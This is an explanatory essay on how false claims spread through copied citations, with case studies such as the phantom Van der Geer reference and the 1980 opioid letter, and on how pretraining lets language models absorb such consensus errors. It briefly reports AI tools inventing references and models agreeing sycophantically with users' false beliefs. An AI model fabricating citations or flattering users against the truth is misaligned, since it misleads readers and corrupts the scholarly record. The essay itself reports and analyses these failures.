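# How language models learn errors that spread through copied citations

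## What is a consensus error, and why might a language model repeat it?

A consensus error is a false claim that most texts on a subject repeat. In scholarship, such errors can arise from a common habit. An author copies a reference or a finding from an earlier paper without opening the source, and later authors do the same. Readers who then see the claim in many places may count each one as separate support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can state about the world from very large collections of text, including scholarly papers. Whether they also learn these errors depends on how the copies spread and how training treats repetition.

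### An article that nobody wrote

The publisher Elsevier shows authors how to format a bibliography with a sample reference to an article it made up. The reference is to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of J. Sci. Commun., dated 2000. Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, noticed it in a journal's guidelines because he had once had a colleague called Van de Geer. When he looked for the article, he found only a journal with nearly the same title, which had started in 2002 and so could hardly have reached volume 163 by 2000. He also found nearly 400 papers that cited the article.

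Kroonenberg took the puzzle to Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of international management who studies citations. Harzing (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, counted 398 citing papers in Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications. Nearly 90% of them were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. She then came across a conference submission template that was still online and explained the citations. It was laid out as a complete paper and included the Van der Geer reference as sample text for authors to overwrite, which some evidently had not done. When Retraction Watch, in *The "phantom reference"* (2017), asked several of the citing authors about the reference, they all attributed it to some kind of mistake.

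Forgotten template text doesn't explain every citation of the reference. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most cited papers in her set, and in eight of them the reference was cited for a specific statement that had nothing to do with writing articles. She suspected that numbered references make such mismatches hard to spot, and that the typesetting software might have a bug. Several authors also seem to have copied the reference from earlier papers without checking it, according to a Rutgers University Libraries guide that describes a follow-up article, *The phantom reference and the propagation of error*.

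People kept citing the phantom article after press coverage in several countries. Two years later Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, put the count above 500, and 19 journal articles had cited the phantom in 2018 and 2019 alone. Elsevier's help page *How should I prepare the references in my manuscript?* (2025) still prints the sample. The sample now has a digital identifier like those of real articles, and a second version next to it places the same article in the journal *Heliyon* in 2018.

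A consensus error need only be common among the texts that address the matter, so it can be rare in the literature as a whole and still be the majority view on its subject. Harzing points out that fewer than one Procedia paper in 200 contained the phantom reference, but very little mentions the phantom article except the papers that cite it as real and the blog posts and news stories that expose it.

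### Wrong references, wrong claims, and copies of both

Medical researchers who check references distinguish citation errors from quotation errors, as Baethge and Jergas (2025) explain in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. A citation error is a technical fault in the reference, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a statement that the cited source does not support. In one example from the review, a paper claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. In a milder case, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" was cited as 42 patients. Citation fidelity is how closely a citing sentence matches what the cited paper reported. The phantom reference began as an extreme citation error, and it also became a quotation error wherever an author cited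 it to support a statement.

Quotation errors are more serious than citation errors for a language model, because they put false statements about the world into its training text. A wrong page number mostly inconveniences whoever looks for the page. Citation errors are useful for tracing copying, however, because they are often so arbitrary that two people are unlikely to make the same one by chance. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal published a well-known paper called "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results". According to *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, on the Groningen psychology blog Mindwise, a 2012 editorial gave the title as "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and 21 other papers then printed the same wrong title. Those papers are much more likely to have copied it from the editorial, or from one another, than to have each invented it separately.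 An error taken from an earlier text is called a copied error, and one that an author makes without copying is called an independent error.

An older case lasted half a century. In 1887 the Prague pathologist Jaroslav Hlava published a paper in Czech titled "O úplavici" ("On dysentery"). A German abstract published that year mistook the title for the author's name. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* (Agaimy, 2025) recounts that writers around the world then cited the experiments of one O. Uplavici, and that an index of medical zoology listed him as a doctor. The English protozoologist Clifford Dobell obtained Hlava's original, had it translated, and published an obituary of the imaginary doctor in 1938. Garrison, Morton and Norman's bibliography of the history of medicine also describes the name as a mistake that writers copied for many years.

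Authors can copy an error even when they have the source in front of them. Mindwise cites a statistics quiz from a 1986 book. The quiz describes a statistical test on two groups of 20 people and gives its degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, as 18 instead of 38. Four later publications on how badly researchers understand statistics reprinted the quiz almost word for word, including the error.

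Copying also changes the pattern of errors across a literature. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) contrasts random errors with coherent ones in a model's training text. A coherent error takes the same form wherever it occurs, as a copied error usually does. Random errors differ from text to text, as one would expect when people make mistakes independently. For example, if 100 papers give the date of an experiment, 30 might have it right. If the other 70 err independently and give 35 different dates, two papers to each, the true date is still by far the most common answer. If all 70 copied one wrong date, that date outnumbers the true one by more than two to one. The papers are equally accurate on average in both cases, but a reader who goes by the most common answer gets the date wrong in the second.

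### Why a hundred copies are no better than one

Suppose a laboratory reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, and 99 later papers repeat the finding with a citation. If their authors never looked beyond the first report, they would have written the same sentences even if the laboratory had been wrong, so the 99 papers add no evidence that the finding is sound. Repeat trials by 99 other laboratories would add evidence, because most of those laboratories would probably have noticed if the drug did nothing.

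This holds strictly only for blind copies. An author who reads the source first, or who would have dropped a claim that clashed with her own data, adds some evidence, though usually less than a new measurement would. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has ways of estimating how many copies are blind.

Repetition can be mistaken for verification. Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' citations. Han, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* how someone who searches for a non-existent article finds traces of it and takes them as a sign that it exists. They examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and neighbouring fields, published between 2023 and 2025, and found that 69 contained at least one reference they could not verify. Some of those references may point to obscure publications or contain simple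 mistakes. But if later authors check such a reference only by searching for its title, the results may be earlier copies of the same reference.

### How a language model takes in text

A language model learns from a body of text called its corpus, which for a large model includes web pages, books, computer code and scholarly papers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model is trained to predict the next token in this corpus. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. As this is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, because facts help to predict words.

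Pretraining improves an average score over the whole corpus, and every occurrence of a sentence counts towards that average. A claim that appears in 100 documents therefore adjusts the model's parameters about 100 times, in roughly the same direction, while a correction that appears in one document adjusts them once. Each adjustment gets smaller as the model comes to expect the claim, so the hundredth copy has less effect than the second. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or whether the documents copied it from one another, so copies that add no evidence for the claim can still have a large effect on what the model learns.

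When texts disagree, a model that cannot tell from the context which version is coming gets its best score by frequency matching, which means giving each version a probability equal to its share of the text. If nine passages in ten name the wrong discoverer, the model gives that name a probability of about nine tenths, and a program that always prints the most likely continuation will name the wrong discoverer every time. Real models do have context, however. A blog post about academic myths contains many signs that a correction is coming, and a model can learn to expect the false version in one kind of document and the true one in another. Developers remove many duplicate documents before training, but this does little about a claim that 100 authors have each put into their own words.

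Pretraining on its own yields a program that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers and feedback, often people's choices between two answers. *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024), a survey of false output from AI systems, describes training on example answers as a way to enable a model to use the knowledge it acquired in pretraining. Developers can correct famous misconceptions during post-training, but they are unlikely to have an example for each obscure claim in the scholarly record. Researchers often study the effects of planted falsehoods through continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on a smaller added corpus.

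Many assistants also use retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents, for example through a web search, and gives them to the model with the question. The answer then depends partly on those documents, which may contain the same copied error.

### Three causes of a false answer

A model can give a false answer for many reasons besides copying. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort the causes by whether they arise from the data, during training or when the model answers. For copied errors, it is more useful to ask what the corpus contained on that point and what the user contributed.

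A model's training text may state a falsehood more often than the truth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the text a model learned from, so that the training objective rewards it. One of its examples is the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, which GPT-3, a model from 2020, repeated. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) gives the example of the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which many texts repeat although other inventors had made electric lamps before him.

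A model may also get a fact wrong because its corpus hardly covers it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly. A model that has not learned a fact tends to produce something plausible. Lin and colleagues give a related example from arithmetic. Asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, when the product is 152,643. It made this error because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training examples, not because many web pages gave that answer. Lin and colleagues expected models that learn their corpus better to make fewer such mistakes but more imitative falsehoods, because they also reproduce the corpus's misconceptions more accurately.

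A model can also give a false answer because of how the user frames the question, even when the corpus is sound. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Its example is a user who has heard that the sun revolves around the Earth and asks the model to confirm it. Almost everything written on astronomy in the past few centuries contradicts that user, so a model that agrees is not following the majority of its corpus. The survey cites research that traces the behaviour to post-training, where the people choosing between answers sometimes favour the one that agrees with them.

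In principle, one can tell these causes apart by asking the same question several times in neutral words. A model that is guessing will often give different wrong answers, while one that has learned a consensus error should repeat the same one. A sycophantic answer should change when the user's stated opinion changes. But the causes overlap in the cases where copied citations spread errors. A minor point in a specialised field may appear in only a dozen texts, all of which trace back to one careless paper, so coverage is thin and most of it repeats the error.

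Copied citations bear on the first cause, a corpus that mostly states the falsehood. The evidence must show whether copying makes a falsehood common and uniform enough for a model to produce it instead of the truth. How common it becomes depends on how many authors copy without checking the source and whether corrections also enter the corpus. Even a widely copied falsehood may not be uniform, because a claim that changes a little each time someone repeats it may end up as varied as a set of independent errors.

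## How often do scholars copy references instead of consulting the source?

Scholars seldom say where they got a reference, so most estimates of copying rely on mistakes in reference lists. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury counted the misprints in citations to a famous physics paper and estimated that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it. Their count is good evidence that physicists copied most of their references to that paper, but weaker evidence about whether they had read it.

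### Misprints as markers of copying

The physics paper, by Kosterlitz and Thouless, appeared in 1973 in volume 6 of the *Journal of Physics C*, starting on page 1181. By late 2002, the citation database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) listed 4,301 citations to it, of which 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year. Those 196 citations contained only 45 distinct misprints, even though two misprints counted as the same only if every digit matched. The most common, which gave the page as 118, appeared 78 times.

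Because independent slips would rarely match, Simkin and Roychowdhury treated the repeats as copies. Call the total number of misprinted citations T and the number of distinct misprints D. Then T − D citations, 151 in this case, repeat a misprint that somebody else had already made. The other 45 authors might have worked from the original and mistyped it, and the first estimate gives them the benefit of the doubt. The share R of citing authors who consulted the original is then

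R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

Assuming that those 45 authors had seen the original is too generous, because an author can also mistype a reference while copying it. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, a popular account from 2006, Simkin and Roychowdhury reach the same figure without this assumption. They use misprints to estimate how often references in general are copied. The average misprint had (T − D)/D = 151/45, or about 3.4, later copies. Someone who copies a reference without checking it can't tell whether it is right, so correct references should also have about 3.4 copies each. There are then about 3.4 copies for every citation taken from the original, so citations taken from the original make up 1/(1 + 3.4), or about 0.23, of the total.

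A small correction remains. Some copiers mistype the misprint they are copying, and their citations then look like new misprints when they are really copies. Allowing for this, with N as the total number of citations, gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,105/4,256) ≈ 0.22.

In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) report the same calculation for twelve well-known physics papers. R ranges from 11%, for a 1974 paper by K. G. Wilson with 263 misprints of 32 kinds, to 58%, for a 1978 paper by M. J. Feigenbaum with 36 misprints of 21 kinds. Because these counts are small, the estimate for any one paper is unreliable. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they pooled the data for all twelve papers, assuming R was the same for each. The pooled estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that R was below 34%, and the differences between papers were no larger than chance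 would produce if R were 20% for every paper. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

### How a misprint spreads

The same authors built a simple model of how a paper collects citations. Each new citing author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original, or in the original itself. She takes the details from the original with probability R, and copies them from wherever she found them with probability 1 − R. Either way, she makes a new misprint with probability M.

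A citation can therefore go wrong through a new slip, or because the author faithfully copied one that was already wrong. The chance that an author copies without a new slip is α = (1 − R)(1 − M). If a share s of the existing citations contain a misprint, the next one will contain a misprint with probability M + αs. The share stops changing when this probability equals s:

s = M + αs, so s = M/(1 − α) = M/(R + M − RM).

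With R = 0.2 and M = 0.01, s is 0.01/0.208, or about 4.8%, nearly five times the 1% error rate without copying. In the Kosterlitz and Thouless case, 4.6% of citations had misprints, but this is a weak test of the model because R and M were estimated from the same counts.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's own mistake provides a broader check. In an early report on citation counts, they described a data set from the journal *Physical Review D* as covering more than 24,000 papers. They later explained that 5,735 of those "papers" were misprinted references that the database had listed as separate works. These misprints accounted for 17,382 of 351,868 citations, or 4.9%, and each distinct misprint appeared about three times on average. By the D/T rule, R is therefore about a third. These figures cover a whole journal and not just its celebrated papers, though they still come from physics.

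Correct references remain more common than misprints because most authors who copy a reference copy a correct one. In the model's steady state, misprints outnumber correct citations only if R is below M/(1 − M). Authors would have to consult the original about as rarely as they make slips, which is roughly one author in a hundred if M is 1%. The model also takes a long time to reach its steady state. Even if nobody ever consulted the original, a 1% slip rate would produce misprints in only about 8% of the first 4,301 citations. So a citation error is unlikely to become a consensus error in this way if a correct version existed from the start, as it did not for the phantom reference.

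#### Early and late errors

When an error first appears matters a great deal. Suppose an author makes a new misprint in the nth citation of a paper, and K citations carry it by the time there are N. The next author repeats it with probability αK/N, so K grows at the rate

dK/dN = αK/N, which gives K = (N/n)^α on average.

With R = 0.2 and M = 0.01, α is 0.792. A misprint made in the 20th citation would then appear in about (4,301/20)^0.792, or 70, of the first 4,301 citations. One made in the 2,000th would appear in only about 1.8, including the original misprint. These figures are averages calculated from the model, not counts from any literature. Chance has a large effect on a single misprint, since one that nobody copies in its first years may never spread.

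The early misprint's share of citations falls from 5% (one in 20) when it first appears to 1.6% (70 in 4,301) by the end. The share falls because a fifth of authors consult the original and some of the copiers introduce new slips. If everyone copied perfectly and nobody consulted the original, α would be 1 and the misprint's share would, on average, stay at 5% indefinitely.

The model fits the data only roughly. It correctly predicts that a few misprints will be very common and most will be rare, but it limits how steeply their frequencies can fall from the most common to the rarest. The exponent for this decline equals α, so it cannot exceed 1, but the best fit for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper was 1.05. Simkin and Roychowdhury respond that the exponent changes little with R when R is small, so they estimate R from the total number of misprints instead. Citations of Wilson's 1974 paper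 contained 263 misprints, more than the 239 the model predicts even if nobody consults the original, though almost 5% of simulations with R at 0.2 produced 263 or more.

Copying may also affect which papers become famous. Of the roughly 18,500 papers in the *Physical Review D* data, 44 had at least 500 citations, which would be practically impossible if citations were distributed at random. Simkin and Roychowdhury obtained about the same number from a model in which all papers are equally good. In the model, each author cites five papers picked at random and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. A high citation count therefore need not reflect hundreds of separate judgements of a paper's merit, though Simkin and Roychowdhury don't deny that some papers are better than others.

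### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

Press coverage took the finding to mean that scholars had not read the papers they cited. New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* reported that for at least 77% of the misprinted citations "no one read the paper". In *Sloppy Science*, a blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy called this a fallacy. He had often read a paper one day and looked up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another day. A typo picked up that way would show that he had copied the reference, but he would still have read the paper.

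Simkin and Roychowdhury had partly anticipated the objection in their 2002 report. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the original had little reason to copy. They added that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the misprint. They defined a "reader" generously, as anyone who had at least consulted a trusted source such as the paper itself or a well-checked database. They later conceded that nobody can strictly prove that a copier has not read the paper, but they kept the word "non-reader" because they considered not reading the simplest explanation.

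The blogger's objection seems right. Misprints are evidence about where an author got the volume and page number, but they don't show how many of the copiers had also read the paper, and the simplest explanation for one author's habits may be wrong for another's. *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a physicist who had studied citation statistics and thought the share who read the original was nearer 50% than 20%. But the generous definition of a reader could also overcount readers, since it would include an author who takes the reference from a database without opening the paper.

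Even on that definition, R also understates the share of citing authors who consulted the original, because it applies only to authors who found the paper through somebody else's reference list, and some find it directly. This makes almost no difference for a paper with thousands of citations, but it matters for obscure ones. With R at 0.2, Simkin and Roychowdhury calculate that about four of the authors who cite a paper with ten citations consulted it. Their average share for *Physical Review D* is about 33%.

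### Were the repeated misprints really copies?

In *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list post that borrowed the report's title, Stegmann (2002) argued that the equations probably needed changing because they ignored the database's input errors. Stegmann, who worked at a medical library in Berlin, checked five of the papers that the database listed as citing page 118. Two had printed the wrong page, but the other three had correctly printed 1181 and the mistake was in the database.

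Simkin and Roychowdhury then compared 88 supposedly misprinted citations with the original articles. The misprint was really there in 72, while the other 16 were correct in the article. They judged this 18% error tolerable. Their sample is much larger than Stegmann's, but his five papers all concern the one misprint that supplies 78 of the 196 cases, which is 1181 with its last digit missing. Most of the citations would still be copies if some or all of those 78 cases were discounted. If three fifths of them were database errors, T would fall to about 149 and D/T would rise to 0.30. Leaving out all 78 gives 44/118, or 0.37.

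Database errors of this kind still occur. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined 828 references, all in computing education papers, whose author names seemed not to match the cited works. Of these, 229 were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the publisher's database.

Some identical misprints could also arise by chance, because some slips are easier to make than others. About two thirds of the distinct misprints in the physics data were a single wrong digit, a missing or extra digit, or two neighbouring digits swapped. A typical reference allows more than fifty such slips. If all were equally likely, each would account for about four of the 196 misprints. For one slip to appear 78 times, its probability would have to be about 0.4. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider that extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that the relative likelihood of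 different slips needs more study.

They also found authors repeating their own mistakes. Counting a misprint only once when it recurs in papers that share an author removes 39 of the 196 misprints and raises D/T to 0.29. The figure is the same if authors who repeated their own misprints are counted as readers.

An older study seems to show much less copying. In 1983 R. N. Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Only 34, or 23%, repeated the book's version of the title. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that Broadus assumed anyone who copied the reference had copied it from the book, but that many may have copied it from another paper that had the title right. They offer no data for this, but it is consistent with their model, in which most copied references are correct. Broadus's 23% is best read as the share who copied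 this error, directly or indirectly. The rest could have copied a correct reference or checked the article. In 1995 Hoerman and Nowicke followed a distorted quotation instead of a reference and found that six of seven papers repeated all three distortions, though seven papers are too few to establish a rate.

### Evidence from outside physics

The original study examined twelve famous physics papers, because only heavily cited papers collect enough misprints to analyse. In *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, Liang and Zhong (2023) studied the two most cited papers in the world, both biochemistry papers that describe laboratory methods for working with proteins. They focused on references with both the volume and the first page wrong, because two authors are very unlikely to make the same double error independently.

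Liang and Zhong found 665 double errors, in 370 different forms, in citations of a 1951 paper by Lowry and colleagues. They found 463, in 225 forms, for a 1970 paper by Laemmli. They did not estimate R, but the simple D/T rule gives 0.56 and 0.49, which puts the share of copied references at about half instead of four fifths. When single errors are included, the count for Laemmli's paper rises to 16,622 errors in only 559 forms, and D/T falls to about 0.03. That figure probably greatly overstates copying, because authors can more easily make the same single error independently, and a systematic fault in a database could also produce thousands of identical ones. Liang and Zhong took their errors from Web of Science, so Stegmann's criticism applies to their counts too.

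They also traced how the double errors spread. Some authors cited the paper they had apparently copied the reference from, while others seem to have copied it without citing that paper. Many had copied from their own earlier work. For example, 13 papers with at least one author in common gave the wrong volume and page for Lowry's paper between 1999 and 2007. An author who reuses her own reference list may well have read the source years before, which is another reason not to assume that people who copy a reference haven't read the source. The more common double errors in citations to Lowry's paper appeared from 1971 to 2017.

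### Reference software and AI

Many researchers now keep references as BibTeX entries, blocks of text from which a program formats the bibliography, and they can copy a reference by pasting its entry from a website or a colleague's file. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 97 researchers that received 94 valid responses. Of the authors, 41.5% admitted pasting BibTeX entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey is small and doesn't show what share of references authors paste unchecked, so its figures are not comparable with R.

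Simkin and Roychowdhury considered a version of their model that resembles pasting, in which authors who consult the original still make slips but those who copy a citation copy it perfectly. The share of misprinted citations then settles at M, the chance of a slip, so copying no longer multiplies the error rate. With M = 0.01 and R, the share of authors who consult the original, at 0.2, a paper with 4,301 citations would have about 43 misprints of only nine kinds. The ordinary version of the model gives about 207 misprints of 43 kinds in its steady state. Pasting should therefore produce fewer errors overall, with about the same number of copies of each. However, if the entry on a popular website is wrong, everyone who downloads it will have the same error without having copied it from another paper.

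AI tools introduce a different kind of error. *谁的锅？*, an article in the Chinese press by 李 and 梅 (2026), describes a commentary that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed identifiers of their sources, which are catalogue numbers for medical papers, and asked it to format them as references. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be traced. A false reference produced this way is not evidence that the authors copied it from another paper, and they may have read the correct source.

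Many AI errors also mix true and false details. Denny and colleagues identified 30 references with fabricated details in computing education papers from 2025 and 2026. They could find no such publication for 13 of them. The other 17 combined a real title with invented or incorrect details, and all 17 had at least some of the authors' names wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for non-existent titles in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They attributed to AI any rise in untraceable references above the rate before chatbots, and estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. Among preprints from the biology server bioRxiv that they followed to publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

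Authors can then copy these references like any others. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar already lists a growing number of non-existent works because other papers cite them. Some researchers may have copied these citations from one another's papers, but identical errors are now weaker evidence of copying, because a language model can give the same invented reference to people who have never seen each other's work. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on fictitious researchers in the academic record, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A preliminary study covered in La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) found 1,655 records that credit work to apparently fictitious authors. Anyone repeating Simkin and Roychowdhury's analysis on recent papers would first have to separate the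 authors who copied an invented reference from those who got it from the same chatbot.

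## How does a misquoted finding become accepted fact?

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have looked for quotation errors, in which the cited source does not support the statement, and they find them in about one quotation in six. This rate is well above the misprint rate in physics but too low to explain how a false claim comes to dominate a literature. For that to happen, many authors have to make the same error, and the sources that contradict it have to be overlooked.

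### How often do authors misreport their sources?

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations in medical publications against the cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and 8.0% are seriously wrong, which usually means that the source does not back the claim at all. The other errors are mostly minor ones, such as a slightly wrong figure, or secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from elsewhere. The error rate did not improve between 1984 and 2022. It was slightly lower in journals whose papers attract more citations, but the link was weak.

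Earlier reviews gave higher figures. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, lists estimates of 20%, 19.7% and 25.4% and explains that they depend on the denominator. Most of the original studies took a sample of references, counted the wrong quotations and divided by the number of references. But authors often quote the same reference more than once, so the result isn't a true percentage. If 100 references are quoted 156 times and 20 of the quotations are wrong, the error rate is 20% by the old method and 12.8% per quotation. Mogull recalculated the rate from 15 studies, leaving out secondary quotations where he could, and got 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction, the studies behind their earlier figure of 25.4% gave 17.0%.

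The correction may go too far. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the 46 studies, and those studies have an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. The studies also differ so much that a new one could plausibly find any rate from 5% to 46%.

Rates in other fields fall within that range. Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, checked 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight leading psychology journals. They found that 9.5% completely mischaracterised the earlier finding and another 9.3% left out important nuances, for a total of about 19%. *MyCites* mentions a study of 306 ecology citations in which 7.2% had no support in the source and another 11.1% rested on a debatable reading of it. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports a much higher rate, 44.8%, from a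 review of more than 1,400 papers. It suggests that even careful authors make these errors, partly because people remember the gist of a paper better than its details.

None of these rates would produce a consensus error by itself. If 100 authors cite the same paper and each has an independent 8% chance of getting it seriously wrong, about eight will misreport it, and the correct version will keep a large majority. A false version can become the consensus only if the errors have a common cause. One possible cause is that authors take their account of a finding from a secondary source.

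### Does a claim change as authors pass it on?

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) measured citation fidelity by computer. From about 42 million English-language papers, the researchers selected sentences that give background information and end with a reference to a single source. A program picked out the sentences in each cited paper that state results or conclusions. Another program, trained on annotated scientific sentences, compared the citing sentence with each of these and gave a score from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. Because authors rarely indicate which sentence of a paper they have in mind, the researchers kept only the highest score for each citing sentence. This produced 13 million sentence pairs, with most scores around 3.5.

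Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, recent papers, papers in their own field and free-to-read papers, perhaps because authors report more faithfully what they know well or can easily access. Scores fell as the first author's seniority rose, although Cobb and colleagues found no link between seniority and miscitation in psychology.

Chen and colleagues matched about 50,000 pairs of papers by field and year. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original paper, but one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had itself cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary were less faithful to the original by an average of 0.06 points on the scale from 1 to 5. They were also less faithful when the intermediary had reported the original poorly. Chen and colleagues call this the telephone effect, after the game in which players whisper a message from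 one to the next.

The difference is very small. If each further link in a chain lowered the score by another 0.06 points, which the study did not test, a claim would lose one point after about 17 links. A small average difference can still include a few large distortions among many harmless paraphrases. The intermediaries also may not have caused the difference, because an author can cite a paper without relying on it. Some findings are hard to sum up in a sentence, which would lower the scores of both the intermediary and the later paper even if neither influenced the other.

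The score also does not measure falsehood directly, since a perfectly faithful report of a false finding would score 5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it mixes topic, generality and accuracy and does not correspond to what people usually mean by a miscitation. A fair summary of a whole paper can score low because no single sentence in the paper matches it. An overstatement can score high. In one of their examples, the cited study found that exposure to music and speech before birth "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing sentence makes the stronger claim that such exposure might prevent autistic traits, yet the pair scores 4.1.

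### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The letter contained no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

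Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found that the letter had been cited 608 times by March 2017. Eleven other letters the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Some went much further, including one, quoted by CBS News, that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

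Porter and Jick may have reported their files accurately, although David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases of the time could easily have missed cases. Authors who left out the hospital setting caused a larger problem by turning a narrow finding into a general one. The letter's title made this easy because it mentions neither the hospital nor the patients' lack of addiction history.

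Commercial interests probably also helped the misquoted finding spread. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, around the time the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. In 2007, OxyContin's manufacturer and three senior executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

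Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) doubt that the letter had a profound effect on care by itself. Citation counts can't settle this because they don't show what doctors read or why they prescribed opioids. The 72.2% is also a share of the papers that cite the letter, not of everything published on opioid addiction. Approving citations have become much less common in recent years.

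Another reassuring idea about opioids spread with even less evidence. The idea of "pseudoaddiction", a term from 1989, is that patients who seem addicted may really need more pain relief. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed it by 2014. Only 18 of them added to the idea or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

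A qualification can also disappear when nobody has a commercial reason to drop it. Many psychologists combine the speed and accuracy of people's responses into one number, the inverse efficiency score, which is the mean response time divided by the proportion of correct answers. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, found 19 papers from 2023 alone that credit this kind of measure to a 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby. The chapter contains neither the name nor the formula. Townsend and Ashby's 1983 book does contain the formula, but they adopted it only "for illustrative purposes".

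Later authors mistook the illustration for a recommendation. Some also believed that the score corrects for people who answer more slowly to make fewer mistakes, but computer simulations show that it does this poorly. Christie, one of the three investigators, had named the measure in his master's thesis. Even the 1978 chapter's first author credited the formula to the chapter in a later paper.

### How a research community cited one side

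The opioid letter was a single source that hundreds of authors misreported. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim that had experiments on both sides. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, beta amyloid builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Beta amyloid is a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim and classified the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

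Ten of the most important papers tested whether beta amyloid or related molecules were abnormally present in the muscle. Four supported the claim that they were, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. The other seven patients each had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

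Of the 214 citations to these experiments, 94% nevertheless went to the four supportive papers, about 50 each, and 6% went to the six critical papers, about two each. No paper refuted the critical results; authors just ignored them. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, and one of the two was never cited in that laboratory's later work on beta amyloid.

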